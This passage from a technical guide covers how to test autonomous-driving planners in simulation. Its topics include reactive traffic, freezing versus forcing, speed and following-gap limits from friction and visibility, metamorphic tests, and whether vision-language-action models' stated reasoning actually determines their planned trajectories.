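Learned traffic is closer to the recordings than IDM traffic in every row of the table. IDM vehicles never left the road and seldom hit one another, but they collided with the tested car more often than learned vehicles did.

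These measures don't show whether simulated traffic reacts to the tested car, though. Log replay matches the recordings perfectly because it copies them, but its vehicles react to nothing. A tester should therefore check reactions directly, by making the tested car brake and seeing whether the vehicle behind brakes too, or by edging it into a lane and counting how often another vehicle yields. The results can then be compared with how real drivers behave at a similar junction.

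The choice of traffic can reverse the ranking of two planners. On Peng and colleagues' harder set of scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat the learned planner PlanTF by 75.2 to 60.3 in IDM traffic but lost by 67.3 to 73.4 in learned traffic. PDM-Closed is built on IDM, which may have given it an advantage in IDM traffic. Recorded human drives scored 68.8 in IDM traffic and 85.9 in learned traffic. This supports using learned traffic, since competent human driving shouldn't score as low as 68.8 on a good test. However, the best planner in learned traffic, Diffusion-Planner, is the same type of model as the one controlling the traffic, so learned traffic may also favour planners similar to it.

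Switching from non-reactive to reactive traffic can have little effect on a planner's score. In *MDG* (2025), which used another set of nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92.8 in non-reactive traffic and 92.1 in reactive traffic. Those runs also lasted 15 seconds, too short for a serious jam to form.

### Effects on the rest of the traffic

A car can finish its trip safely while delaying everybody behind it. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures this on CARLA maps of districts in six American cities. Half of its 48 scenarios have continuous traffic. A quarter have a bottleneck, such as a lane restriction, while vehicles keep arriving. In the rest, a lead vehicle brakes sharply and the test records how the vehicles behind respond. Each model drives every vehicle in one version of the test and about 30% of the trips in another.

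Dong and colleagues measure delay as the time a trip loses compared with driving at the free-flow speed. A car that spends a minute at half that speed loses 30 seconds. They also count trips still waiting to enter the road, so a model can't appear efficient by keeping other cars out. They convert eight measures to scores from 0 to 1 and average them into a total out of 100. The table shows the total and three of its parts.

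| | Total | Trips completed | Collisions | Steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM-based program | 71.8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| CARLA's Traffic Manager | 64.6 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| LEAD | 54.2 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| UniAD | 49.2 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Alpamayo | 37.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The two rule-based programs outperformed all three learned models. LEAD, the project behind TFv6, completed only about 56% of the trips in the time available, although TFv6 scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive. Alpamayo's collision score corresponds to roughly three collisions per vehicle-kilometre. UniAD had the steadiest speeds but completed only a third of the trips, so its speeds may have been steady because traffic was barely moving.

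The comparison favours the rule-based programs, which receive exact positions from the simulator. Alpamayo also learned from real camera images but had to drive using CARLA's rendered ones, so its low score may be due more to the graphics than to the traffic. Running each model on the same streets without other vehicles would help to separate the two effects.

### Freezing and forcing

A planner in dense traffic can fail by freezing, where it stops and never judges it safe to continue, or by forcing its way through and hitting things. Codevilla and colleagues found both tendencies when they trained the same network twice, changing only the random seed. One copy hit other vehicles more often, while the other kept stopping even when nothing threatened it.

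They trace much of the freezing to a form of causal confusion that they call the inertia problem. Stopped cars in the training data usually stay stopped, so the network learns to stay still whenever it has stopped. More data of the same kind made this worse. When they increased the training set from 10 hours to 100, the share of runs that timed out in an empty new town with new weather rose from 4% to 42%.

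A readable output may not show that a car is stuck. The model in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) outputs its trajectory and brake separately. It got stuck on 42 Bench2Drive routes. On 26 of them, the brake held the car still while the planned trajectory had it moving, mostly at 2 to 3.5 metres per second, so an engineer watching the planned path would have expected the car to set off. Testers should save the commands that reach the car as well as the displayed plan.

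Reducing collisions can make a car get stuck more often. When Lim and colleagues added an emergency braking rule to their planner, vehicle collisions on their 76-route test fell from 0.31 to 0.14 per kilometre, but the rate of getting stuck rose from 0.04 to 0.26. The driving score barely reflected these changes, rising from 80 to 81.

Suppose two cars each drive ten routes. Car A stops for good at a busy junction 60% of the way along every route. Car B finishes every route but hits one vehicle each time, 30% of the way along. The driving score uses CARLA's older rule, which multiplies the score by 0.60 for one vehicle collision.

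| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 60% | 100% |
| Vehicles hit | 0 | 10 |
| Routes on which it got stuck | 10 | 0 |
| Driving score | 60 × 1 = 60 | 100 × 0.60 = 60 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% |
| Strict route completion | 60% | 30% |

The driving score and success rate don't show whether a car blocked ten junctions or caused ten crashes. The last row uses a measure from *AppleVLM* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that counts route distance with zero tolerance for offences. On Longest6, a CARLA benchmark, the paper reports that the older model InterFuser completed 88.9% of the route by the usual measure but only 18.9% by the strict one. The paper's own vision-language model completed 68.7% and 60.9%, so it got less far but mostly without offences. A tester can use strict completion to detect forcing, but still needs the number of blocked routes to detect freezing.

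### Failure-boundary profiles

Stopping may be correct, so a car's driving can't be judged only by how often it stops. Bulat and colleagues therefore label each test by whether the car should proceed or stop. One of their seven series of such tests in CARLA uses a narrowing gap between two parked cars, and SimLingo never stopped in that series.

At each value of the measured quantity $x$, such as the width of the gap, they estimate two probabilities. Commitment is the probability that the car attempts the passage, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. Where a series has mixed outcomes, they fit a curve to each:

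$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x^*)}}$$

The probability is one half at the boundary $x^*$, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly it changes. If a car commits at widths where it can no longer pass cleanly, it tries and fails in the range between the two boundaries.

The simulated car is 1.84 metres wide. Allowing for mirrors and a safety margin, Bulat and colleagues treat any gap narrower than 2.30 metres as blocked. TFv6 began to commit at 2.82 metres and to pass cleanly at 2.84, so there was almost no range of widths at which it tried and failed. It was rather cautious and did not attempt 8 of 24 runs at passable widths. SimLingo committed at every width but passed cleanly only from 3.38 metres. BridgeDrive also never stopped, and it pushed one parked car 55 metres.

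Two other series are closer to real congestion. In both, the car has to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the time gap between oncoming vehicles varies. A gap counts as usable if the car can cross from a standstill with half a second to spare. Bulat and colleagues label the gaps after the runs, using recordings of how the traffic actually moved. In the series that varied the oncoming speed, the car took 2.02 seconds to cross 14 metres at its peak acceleration, a harsh 7.04 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second squared, the crossing would take about 3.8 seconds, so a tester should set the threshold for a usable gap from the acceleration the real car will use.

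Bulat and colleagues summarise each model with its decision accuracy:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of clean passes when passable} + \text{share of stops when blocked}\right)$$

The table sets this beside the driving score. Decision accuracy and the average driving score cover the parked-car series and the two left-turn series.

| | Stops at blocked widths, of 12 | Driving score at those widths | Waits at short traffic gaps, of 29 | Average driving score | Decision accuracy |
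|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 12 | 37.8 | 13 | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 6 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 | 0 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0 | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0 | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0 | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 3 | 71.8 | 0.26 |

SimLingo has the highest driving score at the blocked widths because it drove through the parked cars and got credit for the rest of the route. BridgeDrive also drove through them but has the lowest score at those widths. Its average driving score is still the fourth highest, while TransFuser++, which stopped at every blocked width, has the lowest average. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD stopped for parked cars but never waited for a longer gap in moving traffic.

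Decision accuracy can also give opposite behaviors the same score. Another trained version of PlanT 2.0 scored exactly 0.50 by passing cleanly wherever it could and never stopping, and a car that never moved would also score 0.50. The two shares in the formula are therefore more informative than their average.

The boundaries are also imprecise, because each is based on three runs per step. CARLA can give different results even with identical settings, and one test scored 53.7 and then 32.2 when run twice with the same command. The order of the models in the middle of the table changes with the safety margins, but the top and bottom positions don't. Testing all seven models took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

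None of the series varies the density of surrounding traffic, but a tester could do so at a merge, raising it from 10 to 60 vehicles per kilometre of lane in steps of 10. The label is harder to set in this test because, when no gap is long enough, the car should neither wait forever nor push in. Some of the simulated drivers therefore have to yield, as real ones do, and the tester might require the car to merge within, say, a minute.

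### Dense traffic in rain and darkness

Few tests combine dense traffic with bad weather. NoCrash is the clearest example, and its results for CILRS show no sign that either condition increases the effect of the other. In the training town, dense traffic alone lowered success by 55 points, new weather alone by 1, and both together by 50. The interaction, by the formula used earlier, is 50 − 55 − 1 = −6 points, which is small given the variation between runs. The other four models in the comparison each lost between 1 and 9 points when the weather changed in dense traffic.

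NoCrash tests unfamiliar weather rather than bad weather, so it is weak evidence about storms. Its "new" weather is a wet road or soft rain at sunset, while the training weather already includes heavy rain at noon. It also has no night setting.

Recent work mostly doesn't test congestion and bad weather together. Lim and colleagues fixed the weather at a clear sunset, which is reasonable because their planner doesn't use images. Dong and colleagues gave every model the same weather but didn't make it a factor in the test. *DriveE2E* (2025) comes closer, recreating 800 traffic scenes from 15 real intersections in CARLA, with varied weather and times of day. However, scenes recorded in different weather also differ in their traffic, so comparing the rainy ones with the dry ones wouldn't isolate the effect of rain.

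A tester can fill the gap by running a model in light and dense traffic, each on a clear day and in rain at night. Driving 25 routes three times in each of these four settings takes 300 runs. Adjusting the simulated drivers for rain changes the traffic density, so the tester has to measure it again in each setting. The tester also needs to count collisions and blocked routes separately, because rain could make either failure more likely.

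Another useful measure is how often other vehicles move into the space ahead of the tested car. A sensible three-second gap on a wet road at 10 metres per second is 30 metres, well above the average gap at 40 vehicles per kilometre. If other vehicles keep filling that space, the car will keep dropping back, and a tester who sees only its low speed may mistake sensible behaviour for freezing.

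## Checking that driving changes correctly with the conditions

To tell sensible caution from freezing up, a tester has to work out in advance how fast the car should drive and how much room it should leave. Without those figures, the tester can't tell whether a low speed in the rain is a success or a failure.

### Steadiness and adaptation

A car should follow the same line through a bend in fog as in clear air, because the lane is in the same place. It may need to slow down, though, because fog reduces visibility. Steadiness means keeping the parts of the driving that the conditions don't affect, and adaptation means changing the other parts by the right amount.

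Many robustness tests reward a model only for driving the same way in all conditions. *Drive&Gen* (2025) used generated video to test a planner with and without rain, and compared its trajectories with recorded ones. Over five seconds, the average displacement error (ADE) was 0.874 metres in rain and 0.858 metres without it. The paper describes this as a slight loss of performance. If the planner had responded to the rain by driving at 9 metres per second instead of 10, it would have been 5 metres behind its dry-road position after five seconds, and about 2.5 metres behind on average. If the recorded paths were the same in both conditions, a rise of less than 2 centimetres probably means that the planner hardly slowed down. It would then score well for steadiness even though it may have adapted too little to the rain.

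It's better to score the path and the speed separately. The tester should compare the car's sideways position at the same points along the road, not at the same moments. A car that takes a bend at 8 metres per second instead of 10 is 6 metres further back after three seconds, so a comparison by time shows a large difference even if it follows the same line.

### How fast the car should go

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus its braking distance:

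$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $t$ is the delay before braking, and $v$, $\mu$ and $g$ are speed, friction and gravity, as in the earlier formula for braking distance. Setting $d$ to the length of road the car can see and solving for $v$ gives the highest speed from which it can stop in time:

$$v = \mu g\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{\mu g}} - t\right)$$

The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives typical friction values of 0.7 for dry roads, 0.4 for rain, 0.28 for snow and 0.18 for ice. The last row below uses an assumed lower value for even slipperier ice. The delay is 0.5 seconds in every row.

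| Road | Friction | Stopping distance from 50 km/h (m) | Highest speed with 30 m of clear view (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.70 | 21.0 | 62 |
| Wet | 0.40 | 31.5 | 49 |
| Snow | 0.28 | 42.1 | 42 |
| Ice | 0.18 | 61.6 | 34 |
| Very slippery ice | 0.10 | 105.3 | 26 |

On a street with a 50 km/h limit and 30 metres of visibility, a car needs to slow down very little if the road is wet and not at all if it is dry. A test that requires a lower speed whenever there is fog would therefore wrongly fail some cars. On ice, with the same visibility, the car needs to drive at roughly half the speed, though the safe speed depends heavily on the kind of ice. A model that correctly outputs "icy road" may still drive far too fast.

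The calculation assumes a stationary obstacle that the model detects as soon as it comes into view. An oncoming cyclist leaves the car less distance to stop. The model's detection range is also shorter than the official visibility. A tester can measure that range by placing a simulated pedestrian at increasing distances in the fog.

Bends set a separate limit on speed, because the tyres use the same grip for steering and braking. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, a car can go no faster than $\sqrt{\mu g \times 50}$. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.4, this is about 50 km/h, and at that speed the car has no grip left for braking.

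### How much room to leave

In traffic the car ahead needs some distance to stop too, so the car behind doesn't have to leave its whole stopping distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out the gap it does need. They work for Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and the gap is one rule of their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, which defines when a car is driving carefully enough not to cause a collision. The minimum gap is

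$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at its minimum guaranteed rate $b_r$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

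This example uses a response time of 0.5 seconds and gives both cars the same speed. Accelerations are in metres per second squared.

| | Speed (km/h) | $a$ | $b_r$ | $b_f$ | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, moving traffic | 50 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 13.6 |
| Rain, only the rear car loses grip | 50 | 2 | 3.5 | 8 | 26.8 |
| Rain, both cars lose grip | 50 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 19.6 |
| Dry, queue | 18 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3.6 |
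| Rain, queue | 18 | 1 | 3.5 | 8 | 5.4 |

A longer gap is safer in the rain even if both cars lose grip, because they may not lose it equally. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the tyres of two cars don't follow exactly the same tracks. The front car may brake on a cleared strip while the rear one slides on ice beside it.

If the traffic doesn't leave room for a 26.8-metre gap, the car can slow down instead. If both cars are travelling at 36 km/h, the same rain settings require only 16.3 metres. A tester should therefore accept either a longer gap or a lower speed, provided the gap is long enough for the speed.

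No single setting works everywhere, because the gap a car needs depends on how well it and the car in front can brake. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres. They also corrected an omission in the original formula, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has better brakes, it could pass this check and still hit the front car before they stop.

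One way to tune the settings is to infer them from the surrounding traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts other road users' movements, estimates their braking and acceleration limits from their recent motion, partly to avoid excessive caution. This is risky in a queue, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard.

### Relying on the sensors that still work

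A car with several sensors can give less weight to those that the weather has degraded. Guo and Song cite two systems that do this. SAMFusion weights its sensors by distance and weather, while VG-SAF estimates how reliable the camera and lidar data are across the scene. A tester can check such a system by degrading one sensor at a time and recording whether that sensor's weight falls.

*Safe2Drive* (2026) tested driving models in 100 CARLA scenarios. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, left its lane and hit parts of the road layout much more often on stormy nights. LEAD, which also has lidar and radar, did not show this increase, although it failed in other ways in bad weather. The paper concludes that lidar and radar may be necessary. That's plausible, but CARLA's rain doesn't degrade lidar, and the two models had different training data.

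A car with only cameras can use earlier images when the current ones are degraded. Guo and Song wrote a program that detects saturated or blurred regions and fills them in from the last clean frame. If it flags more than a quarter of the image, it substitutes the whole earlier frame. This reduced collisions in the conditions that had harmed each of their three planners and did not significantly increase them on clean images. However, when all the frames in the model's input were degraded, the substitute came from two seconds earlier. A car at 10 metres per second moves 20 metres in that time, and a pedestrian who has stepped out since then isn't in the old frame.

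Both methods mainly restore steadiness, but neither lowers the speed on a slippery road. Repairing an image could even remove the cues that would make a planner drive cautiously.

### Setting limits from grip and visibility

The most direct way to get adaptation is to feed the conditions into the rules that limit the car. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, did this with a vision-language model that looks at the front-camera image every two seconds. It labels the road surface as dry, wet or snow, and also labels the weather, time of day and street lighting. A fixed table converts the labels into a friction value and a visibility score $o$ between 0 and 1. The friction value caps the braking rate in the RSS formula, and the visibility score adds a margin to the gap:

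$$\Delta = (d_0 + \tau v)(1 - o)^{\alpha}$$

The constants $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the margin grows. A conventional controller chooses the steering and braking within these limits 20 times a second. An engineer can read the labels, which are the only model outputs that affect the limits, and so can trace a wrong limit back to a wrong label.

Yang and colleagues compared this system with three others in CARLA, lowering the tyre friction to match each surface. One had no safety limits. Another had the same limits fixed at dry, clear-day values. The third, VLM-MPC, uses a vision-language model to set the speed and gap but has no friction limit. The table gives the average gap to a car ahead at constant speed, and the share of runs without a failure when that car braked hard to a stop.

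| | Gap, clear day (m) | Gap, foggy day (m) | Gap, unlit night (m) | Success, wet road on a rainy night (%) | Success, snow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 23.8 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 5.6 |
| VLM-MPC | 50.7 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
| Fixed limits | 23.9 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Adaptive limits | 24.0 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 100 | 100 |

Only the adaptive system clearly lengthened its gap to the car ahead as visibility fell. With no car ahead, it also slowed from an average of 59 km/h on dry roads to 44 km/h on snow. It completed all 18 snow runs, while the system with fixed limits and the system with no limits each left the lane in 12 of 18.

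A test of steadiness alone would have reversed the ranking. On snow, the other two systems averaged about 5 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 20 centimetres for the adaptive one. But their failed runs ended as soon as the car left the lane, so their average mostly covered the easy driving before that point.

Yang and colleagues' results strongly support adapting to friction. When they switched off only the part that does this, successful runs on snow fell from 18 of 18 to 9. Switching off only the visibility part reduced successful runs on the wet road from 18 of 18 to 17, which is too small a change to show much about whether that part helps. The shortest time to collision is better evidence that it does, since it fell from an average of 4.8 seconds to 2.9.

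After training on CARLA images of the same conditions, the vision-language model got all four labels right on 98.3% of test images, up from 42.5% before. The friction value for "wet" is also unknown on real roads.

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, describes a similar mechanism in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). Its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and changes speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. The company gives no figures for these changes.

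### Scoring candidate speeds

A planner can also consider many speeds and reject the unsafe ones. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues replaced the last stage of existing driving models with one that predicts a path, then scores a fixed set of speeds along it. Each speed gets separate scores for collisions, red lights and stop signs. The software picks among the speeds that pass all three, and brakes if none does. An engineer can see which score ruled out a speed.

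A car travelling at speed $v$ must decelerate at $v^2/(2d)$ to stop at a line $d$ away. During training, a speed scores 1 if the required deceleration is comfortable, 0 if it exceeds a maximum, and a value in between otherwise. Suppose 2 metres per second squared is comfortable and 6 is the maximum. At 12 metres per second with the line 20 metres away, the required deceleration is 3.6, so the score is (6 − 3.6) / (6 − 2) = 0.6. On a wet road the maximum might be 3.9, and the score would fall to 0.16.

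That second calculation is hypothetical, because the published scorer has no input for grip. It learned from labels calculated with one fixed maximum, so a developer who wanted it to adapt to rain would have to retrain it with labels for each surface. A simpler option is to have a separate program calculate a speed with the stopping-distance formula and request it, because the design accepts a requested speed and follows it when the scores allow.

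On Bench2Drive, the new stage raised UniAD's driving score from 45.8 to 74.3 but lowered TFv6's already high score from 94.7 to 92.3. On the hard part of NAVSIM v2, in the rendered scenes, a version of TFv6 without lidar improved its collision-avoidance score from 79.9 to 90.3, but its progress score fell from 89.6 to 78.8, so the car became safer partly by covering less distance. None of these results separates good weather from bad, so they show that the method can choose safer speeds but not that it slows down in rain.

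### Updating the model while it drives

Test-time adaptation updates the model's parameters as conditions change. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adjusted an average of 0.11% of the parameters, which took about 20 milliseconds per update. Each update is meant to make the model's detections more confident and to bring its earlier prediction of the car's position closer to where the car actually went. The software discards any update that doesn't improve that prediction.

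On average, the updates undid 36.4% of the increase in trajectory error caused by fog, noise and other severe perturbations, 30.0% of the increase in collision rate and 9.3% of the drop in NAVSIM score. For example, if fog had raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, undoing 30% of that increase would bring it down to 0.8%.

These gains are mostly in steadiness, and the method could make the model adapt less to the conditions. In the recordings, "where the car actually went" is the path of a human driver with a clear view, so the updates pull the model back towards its clear-day speed. On a real road, the model would control the car, so its predictions would match the car's movement even if both were too fast. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that more confident detections aren't necessarily more accurate.

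Updating also makes testing harder, because the model's parameters change during a drive. Fang and colleagues reset the parameters after each short scene. A tester should also run long drives that pass from fog into clear air, and save the parameters along the way.

### Leaving the operational design domain

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, each with its own limits. The software switches between them as conditions change. It can also switch early, for instance before a bridge when the temperature is close to freezing. Outside the ODD, a defensive mode takes over and in most cases stops the car. They illustrate the proposal with calculations, not driving tests.

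If someone is in the driver's seat, the system can ask them to take over. The UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways allow ten seconds for this. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in that time, so it may already be deep in a fog bank when the driver responds. The system therefore has to be able to drive in fog for those ten seconds, preferably more slowly. A robotaxi has no driver to ask, and a remote operator may be looking through the same fogged cameras. Suspending service before a storm avoids some of these situations, but it doesn't help when the weather changes suddenly.

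To test an exit from the ODD, the tester gradually thickens the fog during a drive and records the car's position when the fog passes the ODD's limit, when the system detects this, when the car starts slowing and when it stops. If a car at 10 metres per second takes four seconds to detect that it has left its ODD, it drives 40 metres outside the ODD in that time. The stopping place matters because a car standing in a traffic lane in fog endangers the people behind it. Further runs should keep the fog just inside the limit to count unnecessary stops. The fog should also be varied back and forth across the limit to see whether the car keeps stopping and starting.

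### Writing metamorphic tests

Testers often can't say exactly what a car should do in a scene, but they can say how its driving should differ between two versions of the scene. A metamorphic test checks such a relation. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a program that calculates sines. Even without knowing the sine of $x$, a tester knows that the program should return the same value for $x$ and $x + 2\pi$.

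A relation has a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the model fails if the inputs meet the first but the outputs break the second. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, write relations in a "Given, When, Then" form borrowed from software testing. Here are three, using the formulas above:

| | Rain | Fog | Traffic density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The car follows another at 50 km/h on a dry, straight street | The car drives alone at 50 km/h on a wet, straight street | The car drives in a lane with 20 vehicles per kilometre |
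| When | Friction falls from 0.7 to 0.4 | The clear view shrinks from 100 m to 30, 20 and 10 m | Density rises to 40 vehicles per kilometre |
| Then the path | Stays within 0.2 m | Stays within 0.2 m | Stays within 0.2 m |
| Then the speed or gap | The gap is at least 27 m, or the car slows until its gap is long enough | Speed is at most 49, 39 and 26 km/h | The gap is at least the RSS minimum at the new speed |
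| But not too much | Speed stays above 35 km/h | Speed is at least 80% of each limit | Speed is within 10% of the lane's average |

The tolerances are examples, and a tester should set them from the variation between repeated runs. The rain test needs a simulator in which rain actually makes the road slippery.

The relations for rain and fog set limits instead of simply requiring the car to slow down, because a car already crawling in a queue doesn't need to slow down further in fog. A similar problem arose when Liang and colleagues used language models to derive relations from German and Californian traffic rules. One relation said that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, and an expert objected that this makes no sense if the car is already driving below 50 km/h.

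They then edited recorded scenes to match the relations and tested six fairly small driving networks. Between 9% and 28% of the tests found a violation, depending on the network and country. Fifteen licensed drivers judged whether the networks' responses were reasonable in a sample of these tests, and agreed with the automated verdict in 66.2% of cases. They considered about a third of the violations false alarms. In one, a network kept its speed when snow appeared, and the drivers found this acceptable. The drivers often disagreed with one another, so neither their judgments nor the automated verdicts are a firm standard. The method also judges slowing by the spread of the six networks' predictions, but a limit based on stopping distance would be easier to defend.

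Only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones passed the validity checks. Most of the others failed because the image editing hadn't produced the intended change, a problem that a simulator avoids.

Metamorphic tests are also useful after a software update. Yousefizadeh and colleagues search for scenes in which two versions of a driving system break a relation to very different degrees. Such a search could find, for example, that a new version no longer slows down for fog, even though its driving score is better than the old version's.

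### Do learned planners slow down?

*SceneFactory* (2026), which introduces a driving simulator with realistic tyre friction, cites a study of everyday human driving in which rain raised the probability of a speed reduction by 23–29%. This figure doesn't show how much drivers slow down, so it can't replace a limit based on stopping distance. *SceneFactory* also notes that comparatively few studies of automated driving in bad weather consider changes in grip.

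Few studies measure whether learned planners do the same, and the available results are mostly discouraging. In Guo and Song's tests, two of three VLAs failed to slow down for a hidden road user. One scene in those tests has a pedestrian 11.6 metres ahead, and every perturbation of it, including fog and rain, made the planned path longer than it had been on the clean images. The model had probably been braking for the pedestrian, then stopped braking when it could no longer detect anyone, and did not slow down for the poor view itself.

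*Safe2Drive* reports a similar weakness when a child appears late. SimLingo kept a high approach speed, had the child in view for only 0.65 seconds, and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. With a half-second delay before braking, a car would have 0.15 seconds left to brake and would slow by only about 4 km/h on a dry road, so SimLingo needed to be driving more slowly before the child appeared.

The clearest evidence that driving adapts correctly comes from Yang and colleagues' system, in which the learned part only recognises the road surface and engineers wrote the rule linking that surface to the speed. The equivalent experiment is missing for VLAs that plan their own speed, but it would be fairly simple. A tester could reduce the visible distance in steps on the same road, record the speed at each step, and plot it beside the limit from the stopping-distance formula. Repeating this on a wet road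 with the same visible distances would show whether the model responds to grip as well as to visibility.

### Too much caution

A car that always drives at 15 km/h would stay within most of the speed limits above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. In their formula, assuming that the car ahead can brake infinitely hard means treating every moving car as stationary. Koopman and colleagues doubt that, on a warm summer day, other road users would accept kilometre-long gaps meant for an icy hill.

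A system that is cautious in one respect may not be cautious in another. VLM-MPC left too large a gap to the car ahead, about 51 metres even on a clear day, which was more than twice the gap left by the systems with RSS limits. Yet it failed half of its emergency-braking runs on snow because it took bends too fast for the surface.

A tester can measure both errors by dividing the car's actual speed by the highest speed it should drive at that point. That highest speed is the lowest of the legal limit, the limits set by visibility and any bend, and the speed of the traffic ahead. On a wet road with 30 metres of visibility, the highest speed is 49 km/h, so a car at 60 km/h has a ratio of 1.22 and one at 20 km/h has a ratio of 0.41. Thin haze that leaves 200 metres of visibility doesn't lower that speed on a city street, so a car that brakes for it gets a low ratio.

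The tester should report the share of the distance driven above 1 separately from the share driven below, say, 0.7. A car that drives half the distance at 1.4 and half at 0.6 has a perfect average of 1.0, even though it is too fast on one half and too slow on the other.

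## Testing whether a model's explanation matches its driving

A car can slow down by the right amount in fog while its model outputs the wrong reason for slowing. Measuring the speed won't reveal this, so testers need to check the explanation too. They can edit the model's reasoning and see whether the trajectory changes, edit the scene and see whether the reasoning and trajectory both change, or compare the stated manoeuvre with the planned one.

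### Editing the reasoning

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate text before they generate a trajectory. A tester can replace the text before the model generates the trajectory, keeping the images, motion history and random seed the same. If the tester changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the road ahead is clear" and the trajectory stays the same, the original sentence didn't determine it. The tester should first check the procedure by reinserting the model's own text unchanged, which should reproduce the original trajectory.

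Manalu and colleagues did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset built on nuScenes, and 349 from NVIDIA's own recordings, with three random seeds each. They made five edits:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with an equal length of dots and line breaks.
- **Swap:** insert the decision sentence from another scene.
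- **Mistake:** have a language model write a false decision, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left".
- **Negate:** reverse the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes proceeding at the current speed.

Even a harmless change of wording can shift a trajectory a little. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

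$$\Delta = D(\text{edited}, \text{original}) - D(\text{paraphrased}, \text{original})$$

Here $D$ is calculated like the average displacement error (ADE), but between two trajectories from the same model. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the edit is 0.6 metres.

For comparison, they blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. The table shows each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement, calculated from their results in metres.

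| | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Camera effect (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA recordings | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA recordings | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA recordings | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 3.28 |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, with effects of 14% to 19%. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. For ORION, a false decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

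Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed its planned path no more than rewording the explanation did. The model apparently plans much the same path without the explanation, which affects the path mainly when it conflicts with the images.

The images still seem to affect the path more than the text does. Negating the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2 metres more than paraphrasing it did. A car that continues at 8 metres per second covers 51 metres in 6.4 seconds, while one that brakes from that speed at 2 metres per second squared stops after 16 metres. Not every negated decision involves such a large change, but if the path fully followed the text, its end would probably have moved by much more than 2 metres on average.

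The percentages depend on how much a model relies on its cameras. A text effect of half a metre is 10% of a 5-metre camera effect but 50% of a 1-metre one, so a tester should report metres as well. The measure also ignores direction, so it would count a path that moved the wrong way.

### Whether the path moves in the right direction

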